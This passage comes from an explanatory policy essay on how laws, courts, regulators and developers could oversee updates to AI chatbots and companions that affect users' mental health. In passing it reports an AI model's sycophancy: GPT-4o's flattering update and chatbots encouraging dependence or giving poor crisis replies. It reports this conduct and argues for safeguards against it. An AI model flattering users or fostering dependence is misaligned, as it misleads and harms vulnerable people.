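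It isn't always clear whether general assistants count as companions. California's definition covers an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, which plausibly describes ChatGPT with its memory switched on. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* warns that under Washington's similar law, a company could become subject to regulation just by trying to build brand loyalty through a chatbot. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are lobbying for narrower wording that would exempt some of their key products from safety rules.

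These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, although the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes that an executive order only instructs federal agencies and is not a regulation.

#### California and flattery

California added rules to protect children in September 2026. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, companies must document risk assessments, publish a child safety policy and set defaults that only a parent can change.

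Lawmakers also considered regulating flattery directly. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June version of one of two parallel bills. That version would have required measures to stop "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and treated it as excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices.

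OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would have been hard to prosecute. OpenAI didn't intend to flatter anyone, so a prosecutor would have had to show that the main effect was to increase engagement. A test based only on whether the chatbot endorsed dangerous plans would be easier to apply and would also cover bad advice that didn't increase engagement.

#### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado has come closest to regulating updates. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) proposes factors for judging whether a company took reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with children. One factor is whether the company's safeguards "remained effective following model updates". Others are whether it tested them periodically in realistic scenarios and promptly fixed any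 weaknesses.

Companies would also send the attorney general a yearly report on the number of crisis referrals, the share that involved a real risk, and how the company checks that its crisis protocols stay reliable after changes to the service. These figures are useful, but each report is due in July and covers the previous calendar year, so a harmful update in January might not show up for 18 months.

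The draft also lists training that promoted sycophancy, or failed to address it, among the signs that a service is designed to simulate companionship. Such a design can affect whether the service is exempt from the law, so retraining could in principle end a product's exemption.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and kept the start date of 1 January 2027. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that final rules would come too close to that date and that businesses should have at least twelve months to comply. Privacy and consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

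### The FTC and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor these products for harm before and after release. The answers could reveal a lot about how companies handle updates, but the inquiry is a study and doesn't require them to test anything.

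Lawsuits put more direct pressure on companies. Plaintiffs in product liability cases usually argue that the product was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. In January 2026, Character.AI settled the first wave of suits over teenagers' suicides. Settlements can compensate families, but they do not produce a court ruling on how carefully a company must test a new version.

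State governments are now suing too. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Calvert expects that case to give other plaintiffs a model to follow whether or not Florida wins. On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A court could therefore set release rules for OpenAI that no legislature has set for the industry.

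Lawsuits come after the harm, and they work best when someone can show which version of the chatbot a person was using. They do leave companies free to improve their chatbots, because US evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety fix to prove that the earlier version was defective.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover many medical devices. The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company could break it without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour. But the ban probably doesn't cover ordinary flattery, and significant harm is hard to prove when it builds up over months.

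The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and track serious incidents, as Dohnány and colleagues note. Developers that have signed the EU's 2025 code of practice also agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and to update their safety reports if a change undermines the original assessment. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

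The rules for the most powerful models are the closest match outside device law to continuing oversight of updates, but they focus on large-scale risks and might not cover an update that made a model slightly worse at comforting people. The safety reports go to regulators, so users may never learn what changed.

### What developers do voluntarily

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality could block a launch. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models. Other developers could reasonably do the same, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a pass.

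OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, with dated versions that anyone can compare. The February 2025 version already included an instruction against sycophancy, yet two months later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. A published specification lets outsiders judge a chatbot against its maker's aims, but they still have to test the chatbot.

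Companies differ in how they retire models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o in 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would let Anthropic study or restore an old model, but it doesn't guarantee that users can keep talking to that model.

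A company can drop a voluntary promise, or sell the product to a buyer who never made that promise. When Character.AI's maker went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale. They warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

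### What outsiders can check

Researchers can test a model through its developer interface, but they often can't be sure which version they are testing. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots*, and only five offered a dated version that the researchers could pin. Developers could change some of the others without notice.

The audit asked each model for mental health advice in 19 invented cases. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. The researchers asked five questions per version, three times each, which produced 855 replies per model and 35,055 in total. They froze their lists of treatments before the tests and plan to release the code and data, so others could repeat the audit after an update.

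This design is good for detecting changes in advice, but each test was a single message with no system prompt, so it would miss much of what users experience in the finished product, especially in long conversations. For instance, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help far more often in ChatGPT than through the developer interface.

Another approach is to track what users say. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched each Character.AI review to the app version available when it was posted, then compared ratings and complaints across versions. It didn't follow the same users over time. A company can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new app, so a bad update might arrive between app releases.

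Outsiders therefore can't check the most important evidence for themselves: the company's test results before release, and what happened to people in distress afterwards.

### Device tools that could carry over

A company could adopt several tools from device law without seeking approval for its assistant or claiming that it treats anyone.

A public change log would be the cheapest option, and it would give users the record of changes that they usually lack. Each entry should include the date, whether the company changed the model, prompt, filters or routing, and the main safety results before and after the change. The company wouldn't need to publish the prompt itself. The log should also cover changes that look routine. In four of the 30 events that Do and colleagues compiled, the company changed the underlying model while the companion stayed available.

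A fixed test set would make those results comparable. Flathers and colleagues' frozen lists are one model, though an independent auditor should keep part of any safety test secret. To test whether a chatbot encourages dependence, a grader could look for behaviour already listed in Colorado's draft rules, such as encouraging a child to keep conversations secret or using guilt to keep the child talking.

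Staged release means giving an update to a small share of users first and being able to reverse it. OpenAI already ran such trials but relied heavily on whether users liked the new version. It could also set limits on poor replies to users in crisis and stop the release automatically if they are exceeded. Large companies could detect a problem quickly. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 got an update, OpenAI's own estimates imply that about 12,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. Under the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise in poor replies from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 such users per version, so the company could have an answer within three days if it could grade their conversations accurately.

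Users also need notice, especially when a company removes a model. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) draws on research into how AI companions end to propose notice, portable conversation histories and help with the transition. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) argues that sudden changes are even riskier on general-purpose platforms than on companion apps, because companies must balance companionship against other product goals and safety policies. Its participants were unlikely to leave when an update disrupted their relationship, so companies can't rely on customer losses to detect updates that hurt people.

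Finally, companies could collect incident reports. The June version of California's bill would have let anyone report a child safety problem to the company and see other people's reports. Each report should automatically record the date and model version.

### Objections to extending these tools

#### Testing would delay safety fixes

Suppose an update would cut poor replies from 3% to 2% among 1,000 people in crisis each week. Delaying it a week for tests would give ten more people a poor reply. Now suppose a bad update would raise the rate to 8%, and the company would need four weeks to notice and reverse it. Releasing that update without testing would give 200 more people a poor reply. If the tests reliably catch such updates, the delay is worthwhile when more than about one update in 21 is this bad.

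In a known emergency, a company should be able to restore an earlier version at once and to release an urgent fix after only the essential tests, as long as it records the exception in its change log. Without this requirement, companies would be tempted to call every update a safety fix.

#### Old versions may be harmful

A company should keep the previous version ready for a while in case the new one fails, but it doesn't have to let everyone use the old one. If the company withdrew a version because it was dangerous, users shouldn't get it back, however much they miss it.

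When a company replaces a model for other reasons, a few months of continued access with current safety filters seems fair. These cases can be hard to tell apart. With GPT-4o, for example, the warmth that people loved may have been closely tied to its flattery. Exported histories also carry some risk, because a new chatbot may pick up the old persona if someone loads months of romantic or delusional conversations into it.

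#### Monitoring exposes private conversations

A change log, notice to users and tests with simulated people don't require anyone to read real conversations. Staged release and Colorado's proposed reports do require some information about those conversations. The reports would contain only totals, but a person or program would first have to assess the messages to count how many crisis referrals involved a real risk.

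Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why people might worry about who can read their chats. A buyer could acquire the company's store of private conversations about users' mental health. People who use a general assistant haven't agreed to treatment, so the case for clinicians reading their chats is weaker than with a prescription chatbot. Companies should rely mainly on automated counts, delete the underlying data quickly, and have people read only conversations that users choose to report. This would miss some subtle harm, but a rule that made people afraid to mention suicide could easily do more damage.

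#### One model serves many uses

The hardest objection to answer is that a strict crisis test could block an update that most people would use for work, because retraining a model to write better code can also change how it responds to someone in distress.

The best reply is to regulate how the finished product behaves in conversations about distress and let the company decide how to comply. It could retrain the model, add a filter or send these conversations to a separate model that changes less often. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a similar design, in which software around the model controls memory and safety separately, and cites evidence that small specialised models sometimes match larger ones on focused tasks. Using a separate model also has a drawback, because some ChatGPT users have disliked being moved to another model mid-conversation.

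Sometimes a company won't be able to separate mental health uses from other uses, and a mental health test will delay an unrelated improvement. That delay seems justified if the new version is more likely to help someone plan a suicide, but not if it is only a little less warm. A failed test should therefore block a release only when the new version is dangerous. For smaller changes in manner, the company should only have to publish the result and warn its users.
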